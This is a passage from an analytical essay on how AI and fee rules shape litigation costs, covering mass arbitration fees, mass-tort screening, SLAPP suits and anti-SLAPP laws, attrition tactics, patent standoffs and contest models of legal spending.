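Many consumer contracts forbid class actions and require customers to bring disputes individually to a private arbitrator. The US Supreme Court upheld such bans in 2011. The bans made small claims nearly worthless because, as Judge Richard Posner had written in 2004, "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". But the contracts obliged companies to pay most of the arbitration fees. Law firms realised that if thousands of customers filed at once, the company would owe millions of dollars before anyone considered whether the claims were sound.

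A dispute with Samsung shows how this works. In September 2022, 50,000 people who had used Samsung devices in Illinois filed demands with the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs arbitrations. They alleged that Samsung had collected face data from their photographs without consent. The AAA's fee for the company was $300 each for the first 500 cases, $225 for the next 1,000, $150 for the next 1,500 and $75 for every case after that:

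*500 × $300 + 1,000 × $225 + 1,500 × $150 + 47,000 × $75 = $4,125,000*

Samsung doubted that the claims were genuine and refused to pay its share of the fees, except for 14 Californians. The AAA offered to let the claimants advance Samsung's share, and when they declined, it closed the other 49,986 cases. A trial judge ordered Samsung to pay, but a federal appeals court reversed the order in 2024. It held that the claimants had not proved they had arbitration agreements with Samsung, and that the contract left fee disputes to the AAA. *Wallrich v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, warns that the ruling encourages arbitration providers to compete for corporate customers by writing rules that favour defendants. The claimants could still sue in court, but they could no longer use the arbitration fees to put pressure on Samsung.

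The American Arbitration Association (AAA) changed its fees in January 2024. The table applies its *Consumer Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2026) to the same 50,000 cases.

| What happens | The company's fee | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants meet the filing requirements | $8,125 flat | $8,125 |
| All cases continue | $325 per case, falling in steps to $100 | $5,375,000 (includes the flat fee) |
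| The AAA appoints an arbitrator for each case | $450 per case | $27,875,000 |
| The AAA schedules hearings | $600 per case | $57,875,000 |

The company also pays the arbitrators $300 an hour, which adds $15 million if each case takes one hour.

The company's first bill has fallen from $4.1 million to $8,125. For that sum, plus the arbitrator's hourly pay, the company can ask a "process arbitrator" to decide whether the claimants met the conditions for filing. Claimants' lawyers pay a flat $3,125 at the start, but moving all 50,000 cases past the first stage would cost them about $3.8 million, unless some clients qualify for a waiver. The fee pressure has therefore moved to later stages. The law firm Goodwin (2024) calculated that a company facing 10,000 cases would pay $5.875 million before it could contest the merits, compared with $15.375 million in initial fees under the old rules.

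In April 2024 a law firm filed 19,541 demands against the games company Sega, and JAMS, another arbitration provider, sent Sega a single invoice for $39 million, about $2,000 per claim. Sega said many of the claims were duplicates or plainly fraudulent, and sued JAMS and the law firm, according to O'Melveny's *Mass Arbitrations in 2025* (2026).

Companies have also rewritten their contracts. Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2025) describes new clauses that may require proof of a claim before arbitration starts, make each claimant certify that the claim is genuine, or group similar cases into batches. O'Melveny finds that courts generally accept clauses that resolve batches at the same time and protect claimants from missing legal deadlines. Courts have rejected clauses that hold most people in a queue indefinitely, and one appeals court refused to enforce Ticketmaster's arbitration terms.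 Another appeals court ruling let the broadcaster Starz consolidate over 100,000 identical demands that could have cost it more than $12 million in fees, according to Benesch's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Mass Arbitration Consolidation* (2025).

Most claims settle or are withdrawn before an arbitrator decides anything. In 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) closed 6,360 consumer cases that had reached the individual stage. According to its *Mass Arbitration in Transition*, 72% settled, 21% were withdrawn and fewer than 1% ended in an award. Nearly all of the settlements came before an arbitrator was appointed. Both sides may have wanted to avoid the appointment fee, though the AAA suggests that the process arbitrator's early rulings may also have helped.

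There is no sign yet that AI has multiplied these claims. The AAA received about 280,000 demands in 2024 and under 105,000 in 2025, while the number of separate mass arbitrations fell only from 92 to 88. A single huge case can move the yearly total, so the drop in demands may not reflect a broader decline. The head of JAMS reported a major upswing in 2026 (Mejdrich, 2026, *JAMS Chief Executive Says Mass Arbitrations On The Rise*).

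In mass arbitration, finding customers and getting correct details from each of them takes much more work than drafting the demands, which are nearly identical within a campaign. Fenwick, a law firm that advises game studios, expects claimants' lawyers to look for a studio with an arbitration clause and an online community of unhappy players, and then to recruit clients there. An AI agent could search the forums, interview the players and complete the intake spreadsheets the AAA requires. But since 2024 the claimants' lawyers have had to affirm that the information in each case is correct, so a firm that signs 50,000 such statements based on chatbot interviews takes a considerable risk.

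### Screening claimants in mass torts

Mass torts are lawsuits in which many people say the same product, often a drug or medical device, injured them. Unlike wiretap claims, they depend on each person's medical history, and reading medical records used to be slow. Asim Badaruzzaman, a plaintiffs' lawyer, says in Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Disrupting Mass Torts With the Promise of Lower Costs* (2026) that firms once had consultants put thousands of pages in date order, and that AI now does this in minutes. His firm has also tested voice chatbots that collect basic information from callers, though he thinks they are good only for narrow tasks.

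Supporters argue that these tools will remove weak claims. Software can detect that a claimant never took the drug, or that several files have the same signature. Samir Parikh, a law professor, points out that money paid for unfounded claims is taken from people with real injuries. Litigation funders, who lend money to these firms, also prefer not to back claims that will fail.

The argument is plausible, but it comes partly from companies that sell the tools. One of them, Theo AI, says its predictions are 95.6% accurate. If that rate applied equally to valid and invalid claims, and 2,000 of 10,000 claimants had invalid claims, the software would catch 1,912 of them and miss 88. It would also reject 352 people with valid claims, who would need a human review to be reinstated.

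Cheaper screening can also increase the number of claims. If checking a caller costs $400 and one caller in ten has a good case, a law firm spends $4,000 to find each client. If the check costs $40, the firm can advertise to groups in which only one person in a hundred has a good case and still spend $4,000 per client. More injured people could then sue, and defendants would face more claims, even if a smaller share of them were weak.

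Weak claims waste a firm's money if the defendant will examine each file, so the firm may use the software to remove them. But if the defendant is likely to settle for a sum based on the number of claimants, the firm has a reason to keep them. The defendant can also run its own screening, and Theo AI sells its tool to large companies for that purpose.

### The forecast of lawsuits as a service

In a *Harvard Business Review* article summarised by Legal Dive, Stephen Heitkamp and Sean West, who founded the risk software company Hence Technologies, predict that people will soon be able to buy automated lawsuits. They describe "litigation-as-a-service" platforms that could flood a company with complaints, much as hackers overwhelm a website with traffic, except that suing is legal. A customer could click a few buttons to file a complaint that costs more to fight than to settle. A competitor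 could use AI to search for public information about a company and file hundreds of copyright and trade-secret cases.

The evidence does not yet support this forecast, because none of the campaigns described here is an automated service of that kind. Debt buyers file huge numbers of suits, but they use lawyers and sue on debts they own. Repeat claimants and a few law firms run the wiretap and accessibility campaigns. The closest example is the shared instructions that immigration applicants used in Vermont, but each applicant filed and paid for their own case. Nothing in Lee's account of the suits against mortgage servicers suggests that a single operator was behind them. Cohen-Sasson found that most AI-looking complaints came from new plaintiffs, which also suggests that they were not the work of a few mass filers.

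Court rules also make such a service harder to run than a cyberattack. A thousand federal suits would cost more than $400,000 in filing fees, and a lawyer or the individual plaintiff must sign each one. A company trying to harm a rival could afford the fees, but the filings would be public and a judge could punish the company for baseless suits.

Mass claims are more likely to start with demand letters, because they cost almost nothing to send and need no court's permission. The letters also leave no public record, so researchers who rely on court dockets could miss a large increase. Heitkamp and West suggest that companies could share data on the claims they receive, as they already do for software flaws, but think confidentiality and antitrust concerns make this unlikely. As a simpler first step, a business group could ask its members each year how many demands they received, how many came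 from the same sender and how many they paid.

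## Costly lawsuits used as a threat

The sender of a wiretap demand letter wants money and stops when recipients stop paying. Other plaintiffs sue to impose legal costs on the other side. They may want a critic to delete an article, or a poorer opponent to give up a good claim, and they can get either without a judgment. In the settlement model, both sides want to avoid the cost of a trial, but these plaintiffs use that cost as a threat. The effect of AI therefore depends on which side's legal costs it lowers.

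### How a weak claim silences a critic

Suppose a blogger writes that a builder's balconies are unsafe. The builder's lawyer demands that she delete the article, she refuses, and the builder sues her for defamation, asking for $500,000. The article is accurate, so she would almost certainly win, but she would first have to pay a lawyer to answer the complaint, hand over her notes and question the builder's witnesses. Keating, Knowles-Gardner and Greenberg (2025), in *Anti-SLAPP Statutes*, estimate that defeating a typical meritless defamation suit costs a median of $39,000. Under the American rule she would not get that money back. Deleting the article costs her nothing, so she deletes it unless keeping it online is worth at least $39,000 to her.

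For the builder, the filing rule has an extra term:

*chance of winning × award + value of the critic's silence > cost of suing*

If a builder would pay $20,000 to make an article disappear, any successful threat to sue that costs less than $20,000 leaves the builder better off, even if the builder would have no chance of winning in court.

Critics who fight these lawsuits can come close to financial ruin. In 2021 the *Wausau Pilot & Review*, a small Wisconsin newspaper, reported that a businessman had used a homophobic slur at a county board meeting. The businessman sued the paper, though three witnesses swore they had heard the word. By the time a court dismissed the case in 2023, the paper had legal bills of $150,000, according to Madden and Granieri, journalists who track such suits at New York University. The businessman appealed, and the paper won after more than three years. It had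 stayed open only because of a crowdfunding campaign.

If AI cuts the builder's cost of suing from $15,000 to $1,000 and nothing else changes, suing becomes worthwhile for anyone who values a critic's silence at more than $1,000, such as a landlord with a bad online review. If instead only the blogger's costs fall, from $39,000 to $2,000, she will probably keep the article up, and the builder will have spent $15,000 for nothing.

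If both sides' costs fall, a single suit no longer frightens the blogger, but the builder can file more of them. Twenty suits would cost the builder $20,000 and the blogger $40,000, about as much as one suit cost her before. Plaintiffs used this tactic long before chatbots. The Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia was facing 48 vexatious suits when she was murdered in 2017, according to *A 2024 Report on SLAPPs in Europe* (2024) by the Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe (CASE), an alliance of more than 110 non-governmental organisations.

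### What the counts of SLAPPs cover

CASE's database held 1,049 suits filed from 2010 to 2023. A year later it held 1,303, according to the Association of European Journalists' *2025 Report*, which summarizes CASE's next edition. Of the 254 additions, 167 were filed in 2024, almost the same as the 166 CASE had counted for 2023. The other 87 were older cases.

The coalition's members report cases they hear about, and researchers check each one for signs of abuse. CASE acknowledges that calling a suit a SLAPP is a value judgement. Its database also leaves out threats that never become lawsuits, although most of the silencing happens at that stage. The database is therefore better evidence of who sues whom than of how many such suits there are. In Croatia, the journalists' association reports at least 696 active suits against journalists and media outlets, with claims totalling more than €3.1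 million, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *CASE Report 2025*. Some of those suits may be justified, but the average claim is only about €4,500, so the number of suits is probably a heavier burden than the amounts claimed.

Businesses and businesspeople brought 45.2% of the suits that CASE recorded for 2023, and politicians brought 35.5%. Of the suits, 36.1% concerned corruption and 16.3% concerned the environment. Most targets are individuals, and journalists are the most common. The figures do not record whether a plaintiff used AI, and they stop at the end of 2024, before most of the growth in AI drafting that researchers found in US courts.

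First Amendment Watch's *Introducing The SLAPP Back Initiative* reports 500 cases in which US judges ruled in 2024 on a motion under a state anti-SLAPP law. Sixty-nine of them involved media defendants. Judges dismissed more than 200 of the 500 in whole or in part.

### Laws that end these suits early

Such a motion brings the main question forward, before the defendant has spent much. Keating and colleagues describe the usual steps:

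1. The defendant files the motion and shows that the suit concerns speech the law protects.
2. Most other work on the case, including discovery, stops until the judge rules.
3. The plaintiff has to show that the claim could succeed at trial.
4. If the plaintiff fails, the judge dismisses the case, and in many states the plaintiff pays the defendant's lawyers.
5. If the plaintiff succeeds, the case resumes, though some states let the defendant appeal first.

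In August 2025, 38 states and the District of Columbia had a working anti-SLAPP law. Ten states still had none in March 2026, according to First Amendment Watch's *The SLAPP Back Initiative*. Seventeen states have adopted a version of the same model law, most recently Missouri in July 2026, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Recent changes in state anti-SLAPP laws*.

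Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid these laws by suing in federal court. Congress has never passed a federal version, and several federal appeals courts refuse to apply the state laws because those laws conflict with federal procedure. The laws can also restrict plaintiffs too much. Washington's supreme court struck down the state's first law in 2015 because it let judges decide disputed facts in cases that weren't frivolous, a role the state constitution reserves for juries. The replacement law uses the ordinary test for summary judgment but applies it earlier.

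AI should make these laws easier to use, since a blogger without a lawyer could draft the motion in an evening. The plaintiff cannot use AI to make up for missing evidence. But a cheaper defence also weakens the penalty for suing. If the blogger spends $2,000 instead of $39,000, the losing builder has to repay only $2,000. If she represents herself, she usually cannot recover anything for her own time.

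### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* (2024) covers suits that pursue unfounded claims mainly to prevent or punish public participation. Judges can look for signs such as an excessive sum claimed, several suits over similar matters, threats, or delaying tactics in bad faith.

The target can ask for a deposit from the claimant to cover the costs of the case, including the target's lawyers' fees. The target can also ask the court to dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, and the claimant must then substantiate the claim. If the suit proves abusive, the court can impose a penalty and make the claimant pay the target's full legal costs, unless those costs are excessive. These remedies remain available even if the claimant withdraws the suit.

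Two of these tools, deposits and penalties, would still work if legal work became almost free. A deposit makes filing cost money again, but only where a judge sees a reason to ask for one. A penalty can be large even when the target spent little on the defence.

The directive's main weakness is that it applies only to civil cases with a cross-border element. AEJ reports that the parties or the court were in different countries in just 8.5% of the suits in the CASE database. The legal definition of cross-border is wider, because a case counts as domestic only if both parties live in the country of the court and everything else relevant is there too. A suit over an article about pollution that crosses a border might therefore qualify. CASE stressed this wider reading in 2024, but by 2025 it doubted that many more cases would be covered. Blueprint for Free Speech reports that a German advice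 centre found a cross-border element in only 11 of roughly 40 cases.

On 7 May 2026, the deadline for adopting the rules, seven of the 26 EU countries bound by them had final laws: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden (van Houtert and Pasqua, *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline*, 2026). The Dutch draft law made a single change, on deposits. In July the European Commission opened proceedings against 14 countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain, according to *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026), a post by EAPIL, an association of private international lawyers.

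Progress since then has been uneven. Campaigners say the decree Italy's government approved this autumn leaves nine in ten cases unprotected (OBCT, *SLAPP, il Governo recepisce la direttiva contro le azioni legali temerarie*). Spain still had no law implementing the directive in early November (El Plural, *La Directiva Europea anti-SLAPP que España no ha llegado a transponer*, 2026). Austria's bill goes further than the directive by covering domestic suits, but it was still a draft on 30 November, when Komarova's *Austria* (2026) published an open letter from press groups asking for a stronger text.

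A second gap is that the directive excludes criminal cases. Many countries still treat defamation as a crime, and 21.7% of the suits CASE recorded up to 2023 were criminal. EAPIL's *Challenges in the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (2026) lists the exclusion of criminal cases from national laws among the most serious problems. Croatia passed its law on 10 June without covering criminal suits, and opposition politicians predicted that plaintiffs would move to the criminal courts (Delač, *Izglasan zakon protiv SLAPP tužbi*, 2026).

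### Wearing down a poorer opponent

Legal costs can also defeat a strong claim. Suppose a dismissed employee has an 80% chance of recovering $100,000 and has $30,000 to spend on the case. Her former employer can draw it out with motions, document demands and appeals. Each round costs each side $5,000, and the court's timetable allows up to twelve rounds. After six, she runs out of money and drops the case, and the company has spent $30,000 to avoid an expected loss of $80,000.

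An employee who expects this never files, so her claim doesn't appear in court records. In Schwartz and Wickelgren's model, the plaintiff gives up because the claim isn't worth the cost. This employee's claim is worth more than the $60,000 that all twelve rounds would cost, but she can't pay for them. A lawyer on a contingency fee could pay, though a small firm facing the same company might turn the case down for the same reason.

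| Whose costs fall by 90% | Cost per round, employee / company | What happens to the claim | Company's legal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | $5,000 / $5,000 | Her money runs out after six rounds | $30,000 |
| Company's only | $5,000 / $500 | Her money runs out after six rounds | $3,000 |
| Employee's only | $500 / $5,000 | She lasts all twelve rounds for $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Both sides' | $500 / $500 | She lasts all twelve rounds for $6,000 | $6,000 |

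The last row depends on the limit of twelve rounds. Without it, the company could exhaust her savings in sixty rounds of $500, for $30,000, the same amount it spent before. When legal work is cheap for both sides, the poorer side therefore relies on the judge to limit the number of motions and demands.

The result also depends on how much of each round's cost is paperwork. She can afford twelve rounds only if each costs her $2,500 or less. If half of the $5,000 pays for witnesses, experts and lost wages, and AI cuts only the other half, by 90%, a round costs $2,750. Her money then runs out in the eleventh round, and the company's tactic works again.

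### Patent standoffs

Some companies don't sue each other for patent infringement because each sells products that probably infringe the other's patents, so a suit would bring a countersuit. Suppose X can expect to win $7 million in damages from Y, and Y can expect to win $5 million from X. Each suit costs each company $3 million. If X sued and Y countersued, X would gain a net $2 million in damages but spend $6 million on the two suits. X doesn't sue because it would lose $4 million overall.

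If only X's costs fall by 90%, a fight would cost it $0.6 million and leave it $1.4 million ahead. If only Y's costs fall, X still stays away. Cheap countersuits can also give small manufacturers a threat they previously lacked. A company whose patents are worth $1 million against X would not spend $3 million to enforce them, but it might spend $300,000.

If both companies' costs fall, X is again willing to fight. Y would lose $2.6 million in that fight, so both companies would be better off if Y paid X any amount between $1.4 million and $2.6 million to avoid it. Cheaper litigation would therefore end some standoffs by leading the company with weaker patents to pay the other a licence fee. Companies with equally valuable patents would still have no reason to fight, even though a fight would cost them much less.

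A company that only buys patents and charges others for using them isn't exposed to this threat. Patent infringement means making, using, selling or importing the invention, and the company does none of these things, so Y has nothing to countersue over. Y also can't threaten to disrupt the company's sales or question hundreds of its engineers.

Suppose such a company holds a patent worth $1 million against Y, and a trial would cost each side $3 million. The patent company would not go to trial, but Y might still pay up to $3 million to avoid defending the case. If only the patent company's costs fell to $300,000, it would be willing to go to trial, and Y would pay up to $4 million. If only Y's costs fell to $300,000, Y would pay at most $300,000. If both fell, the patent company would accept $700,000 or more and Y would pay up to $1.3 million, so they would settle for close to what the patent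 is worth.

Y has other defences. It can use AI to search for earlier publications that show the invention wasn't new, which could invalidate the patent. And since the US Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, a patent owner who wins does not automatically get an order stopping sales of the product.

AI is unlikely to cut the cost of patent cases by 90%, because they need technical experts and often source code inspection.

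### What AI leaves as expensive as before

A blogger who can defend herself for $2,000 may still delete her article, because a lawsuit would take up her evenings and weekends and could cause months of worry. According to the preamble to the European Union directive, SLAPPs typically cause psychological and reputational harm, which is one of the plaintiffs' aims. Lenders, employers or readers may find the accusation online long before a court rejects it. A publisher's insurer may raise premiums after a claim, whoever wins.

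Discovery can force her to hand over private emails, drafts and the names of sources. AI may make this worse. The builder's side used to have to read everything she handed over, which gave the builder a reason to ask for less, but software can now search ten years of emails in minutes. Laws that pause discovery during an early motion therefore protect her privacy and her sources in a way that cheap legal work can't.

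If she values these harms at $10,000, even a free defence would not save an article worth $8,000 to her.

### Personal opponents with a chatbot

In early 2025 a married couple in Florida who owed their homeowners' association a few hundred dollars in late fees sued it without a lawyer, using AI to draft their papers. They argued that a state law made collecting the fees illegal. Harrison Dupré's *Absurd AI-Powered Lawsuits Are Causing Chaos in Courts* recounts the case through a lawyer involved in it. Within weeks, the couple were accusing the association and its lawyers of running a racketeering conspiracy. They filed five, ten or twelve documents on some days, filed disciplinary complaints against individual lawyers and said they had alerted the FBI. When one law firm asked them to show the court their prompts, they refused, saying they were building a legal AI business.

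The court dismissed the allegations with prejudice, so the couple can't bring them again. Their filing fee was roughly equal to the debt. The association won, but it had to pay lawyers to deal with the filings. US courts generally require corporations to appear through a lawyer, so an incorporated association can't cut its bill by using a chatbot instead.

Other lawyers told Harrison Dupré that one dispute cost the client over $20,000 when it would once have cost about $2,000, and that another cost over $70,000 instead of about $5,000. Nippon Life says it spent $300,000 on the suit by the woman who, it alleges, turned to ChatGPT after settling her disability claim. Courts make some people who bring such suits repay part of the other side's legal fees or get permission before filing again, but some state laws rule out repayment.

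The tactic also works for defendants. Sophia Ficarrotta, a lawyer in Washington state who represents victims of partner violence, often faces opponents who use AI. She says this triples the paperwork she has to read and that she has to bill her clients for the time. The court official deciding one of her cases spent an evening on 500 pages of irrelevant AI-written filings. Most of these lawyers spoke anonymously, and their accounts describe the worst cases but don't show how common they are.

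### Cheap defence against cheap attack

Threats of costly lawsuits depend on targets who can't afford to respond, so they could lose much of their force if a tenant or a blogger can answer the same day for a few dollars. Jennifer Gundlach, who directs a legal clinic for self-represented people at Hofstra University, told Harrison Dupré that she has seen such people succeed with AI, particularly when they also get informed guidance.

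The pessimistic view is that cheaper drafting makes it easier for attackers to exploit their advantage over defenders, even if both sides have the same tools. The attacker chooses how many documents to file, and the defender has to check every one. The attacker may lose nothing by making a bad argument, but a defender who misses a deadline can lose the case.

Which view is right probably depends on whether the plaintiff was short of money. Businesses and politicians brought about four in five of the suits that CASE recorded for 2023. Most of them could already afford to sue, so cheaper filing helps them little, while cheaper defence helps the individual journalists they sue. The exception is a wealthy plaintiff who uses the savings to file dozens of suits. For a neighbour or former partner with a grudge, the cost of a lawyer was often the main obstacle, and AI removes it. The likely result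 is that powerful plaintiffs will find it harder to silence critics, and more ordinary people will face suits like the one in Florida.

Once CASE's database covers 2025 and 2026, it could test the prediction that targets will give in less often. It would miss most of the predicted repeat lawsuits between individuals, because quarrels between neighbours rarely concern the public. State court records could show whether more individuals are suing the same person repeatedly, if researchers matched party names across cases.

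## Why both sides may write more without saving money

AI may also increase the amount of work in a lawsuit, which the examples so far have mostly treated as fixed. Lawyers decide how much to write partly based on what the other side writes. If a company's lawyers can draft a motion in an hour instead of a week, they may file several more, and the opponent has to answer them all. The dispute may then cost as much as before, even though each document costs less.

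In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that both sides in American lawsuits may write more without saving money. They distinguish inputs (lawyers' hours), outputs (motions and briefs) and outcomes (a win or a good settlement). AI reduces the hours each brief takes, but clients pay for outcomes, which in court depend on how one side's work compares with the other's. If both sides double their output, neither gains much, and lawyers who bill by the hour have little reason to write less. The argument doesn't apply to work without an opponent, such as writing a will, and applies only partly to negotiating a contract.

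### What happened when documents became digital

Curl and colleagues' main example is discovery, which accounts for a third to a half of the cost of cases that use it. When companies moved from paper to digital files, lawyers could search them much faster, but there was also far more to search. Each side could use that volume to raise the other's bill, either by requesting too many documents or by burying the useful ones among thousands of others. One association of defence lawyers estimated that parties produced over 1,000 pages for every page that appeared at trial.

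Fortune 200 companies reported that their average spending on large cases, those with more than $250,000 in legal fees, rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, an increase of about 40% after inflation. These figures come from the companies that were paying the bills, and they can't show what discovery would have cost without digital search. Curl and colleagues concede that evidence on discovery is thin, and they cite legal scholar Alexandra Lahav, who thinks lawyers exaggerate the problem. Still, the history shows that a large gain in productivity need not lower the total bill.

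### A contest with a price per page

The economist Gordon Tullock analysed trials as contests in the 1970s. In the simplest version, pages stand for effort, and a side's chance of winning is its share of everything both sides write:

*plaintiff's chance of winning = plaintiff's pages ÷ both sides' pages*

Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a page costs each side $50. If both write 500 pages, one more page raises the plaintiff's chance of winning by about 0.05 percentage points, which is worth $50. The page costs the same amount, so the plaintiff has no reason to write more, and neither does the defendant. Each has spent $25,000.

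Now AI cuts the price to $5 a page for both sides. The 501st page is still worth $50, so both keep writing. They stop at 5,000 pages each, when one more page is worth only $5. Each side has again spent $25,000.

The general rule follows from the same reasoning. An extra page raises the plaintiff's chance by the defendant's pages divided by the square of the total. The plaintiff stops when that gain times the stake equals the price of a page. Multiplying both sides of the equation by the plaintiff's pages gives

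*each side's spending = stake × chance of winning × chance of losing*

The price of a page affects each side's spending only by changing the odds of winning. If both sides pay the same price, the odds are even and each spends a quarter of the stake, whatever that price is.

| Price per page, plaintiff / defendant | Pages, plaintiff / defendant | Plaintiff's chance | Each side spends |
|---|---|---|---|
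| $50 / $50 | 500 / 500 | 50% | $25,000 |
| $5 / $50 | 1,653 / 165 | 91% | $8,264 |
| $5 / $5 | 5,000 / 5,000 | 50% | $25,000 |

When only the plaintiff's price per page falls, the defendant is so outmatched that extra pages aren't worth $50 each to it, and both sides spend less. But the defendant now expects to lose about $99,000 in all, up from $75,000, so it has a strong reason to buy the same tools. Once it does, both sides are back where they started financially, but they write ten times as many pages.

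In the earlier settlement model, cheaper trials for both sides could make a deal impossible. But in the contest, the two sides together spend $50,000 on a trial at either price of legal work, so the settlement range stays the same. AI would then reduce settlements only where something keeps the parties from spending their savings on more work.

### When only one side's costs fall

Self-represented plaintiffs have done far worse than the 91% in the table. In Shah and Levy's data, they won less than 1% of the cases that ended early, both before and after AI. The model treats every page as equally persuasive, but a chatbot's page usually isn't as good as a lawyer's, so the price in the model has to mean the cost of a page as persuasive as a lawyer's. Before AI, a person without training might have needed $500 worth of time to write a page that good.

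If the plaintiff's cost is $500 and the defendant's is $50, the plaintiff has a 9% chance of winning and each side spends $8,264. If AI cuts the plaintiff's cost to $430, that chance rises only to 10%, but the defendant's spending rises by 13%. This is close to the extra 10% to 15% that the defence lawyer Kristin White reported. The small rise in the plaintiff's chance would also explain why outcomes have barely changed. In the contest, both sides spend the most when they are evenly matched, so a tool that helps the weaker side catch up makes the stronger side spend more.

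The mortgage servicers in Lee's report seem to be in this position, since their lawyers have to answer even the papers with invented citations.

Regulation also affects whose costs fall. Curl and colleagues list it as the first of three bottlenecks, with the race between opponents second. Every state restricts legal advice from people without a licence, and it is unclear whether these rules cover AI. New York's tick-box form for answering debt suits still asks whether the defendant wants to raise "laches", a defence that the plaintiff waited too long. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain such questions. A federal judge protected the programme in 2022, but an appeals court threw out that order in September 2025. A company or charity offering an AI tool for this would take a similar legal risk, while the debt buyer's lawyers can use AI freely. General chatbots answer such questions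 anyway, so the rules probably hold back specialised tools more than they hold back individuals.

### Evidence that matched effort cancels out

Nobody has yet tested the contest model on AI, but there is good evidence on a similar choice, whether to hire a lawyer. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) examines 814 pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire unions from 1978 to 1995, in which an arbitrator had to choose one side's final offer. It compares the results with earlier studies of dismissed workers and of small civil claims in Pittsburgh.

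| | Neither side has a lawyer | Only the claimant | Only the opponent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay disputes, union wins | 59% | 81% | 29% | 55% |
| Dismissals, union wins | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Pittsburgh, share of the claim awarded | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |

In all three rows, having the only lawyer is a large advantage, but results when both sides have lawyers are not statistically different from results when neither does. A Pittsburgh plaintiff who paid a lawyer a third of the award kept about 43% of the claim when both sides had lawyers, compared with 60% when neither did. Both sides would have been better off if neither had hired a lawyer, but neither could safely be the only one without one. In New Jersey, nearly everyone eventually hired a lawyer.

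The disputes weren't randomly assigned, so lawyers may have picked stronger cases. Ashenfelter and colleagues also found signs that lawyers helped in the early years by talking clients out of extreme offers. The table shows that matched effort can cancel out, but because hiring a lawyer is a yes-or-no decision, it can't show whether people write ten times more when a page costs a tenth as much.

### How much volume counts

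A judge who reads a signed contract with a clear deadline will not be swayed much by 5,000 pages of argument. *Legal Expenditure as a Rent-Seeking Game* (Farmer and Pecorino, 1999) models the chance of winning as depending on both the merits of the case and what each side spends. Suppose each of the plaintiff's pages counts nine times as much because the facts favour the plaintiff. At equal prices, the plaintiff wins 90% of the time and each side spends $9,000. Now suppose the case is even but pages have diminishing returns, so that a side must write four times as much to double its weight with the judge. Each side then spends $12,500 instead of $25,000. Strong facts and diminishing returns make litigation cheaper, but total spending does not depend on the price of a page in either example.

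Volume can also matter more than the simple contest assumes. *Comparative Analysis of Litigation Systems* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 2000) models a court that sees only the quality of each side's case and always rules for the better one. In the textbook version of such a contest, two equal sides each spend half the stake on average. Spending on patent litigation looks closer to this. A 2017 survey cited by Curl and colleagues found that patent cases worth less than $1 million typically cost $500,000 a side, though part of that pays for experts, whom even a small case may need.

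The data don't show that long briefs hurt, though judges often complain about them. *"Too Many Notes"?* (Sisk and Heise, 2015) found that in one federal appeals court, the side appealing won more often when its brief was longer. This may be because complex appeals need longer briefs and also succeed more often. *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal* (Samaha, Heise and Sisk, 2020) extended the work to three appeals courts and found no evidence that short briefs persuade better. However, lawyers wrote those briefs under word limits, when each page took real effort. Length may stop helping once judges know that it takes no effort. In Cohen-Sasson's study, complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law than the others, and judges dismissed them more often.

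### Limits that turn cheaper pages into savings

A page limit can let both sides save money when writing gets cheaper. If a judge allows 1,000 pages a side and each page costs $50, each side might write only 500 and spend $25,000. At $5 a page, each side writes the full 1,000 and spends $5,000, saving $20,000. Curl and colleagues accept that page limits might stop the two sides from writing more and more. But courts limit the length of a brief more often than the number of motions, and discovery has no such limit. Federal rules require discovery to be proportionate to the case, so judges may allow more of it as each document becomes cheaper to find. Limits could also force lawyers to leave out winning arguments, an objection the ABA Journal reported when federal courts considered shorter appeal briefs.

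Checking sets a minimum price for each page. At $275 an hour, the median senior rate in the 2012 cost survey, $5 buys 65 seconds of a lawyer's time. If proper checking takes five minutes, a page costs about $23 even when the drafting is free. Lawyers can't skip this step yet. No model has completed a matter in full on LegalReasonBench, a test built around 50 long legal matters, according to Zhang and colleagues, whose employer makes the test. In the contest, checking doesn't change the parties' total spending, but it shifts that spending from writing to reading and keeps the number of pages down.

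The model leaves out the cost of reading what the other side wrote. If reading takes $10 of a lawyer's time per page, 500 pages cost $5,000 to read and 5,000 pages cost $50,000, as much as the plaintiff in the example can expect to win. The race to write more could then make a dispute more expensive than it was before AI, unless software does most of the reading too.

The third bottleneck Curl and colleagues identify is people's limited time. A judge still has to decide each motion, and a company still has to understand what it signs. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016. A chatbot can add fifty clauses in a minute, but the client needs just as long to weigh them.

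### Which cases fit

The contest model fits disputes with high stakes, lawyers on both sides and evidence that supports both sides, such as commercial fraud, patent and large employment cases. It fits even better when discovery is open-ended. Clients in these cases can expect to pay less for each document, but their total legal bill may not fall.

The model fits most small cases badly. A debt buyer whose opponent never answers wins with one complaint, so cheaper drafting saves it money. A few dates and an order were enough to decide the Vermont immigration applicants' cases, and ten more briefs would have added nothing. In a small claims hearing, the judge may hear both sides for a few minutes and look at a receipt. Neither side has much reason to write more in such cases, and people who could never afford a lawyer are most likely to save money there. An exception is the angry litigant who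 files ten documents a day without caring about the result. The model doesn't account for such people because it assumes that they stop writing when the benefit no longer justifies the cost.

### What dockets and legal bills show

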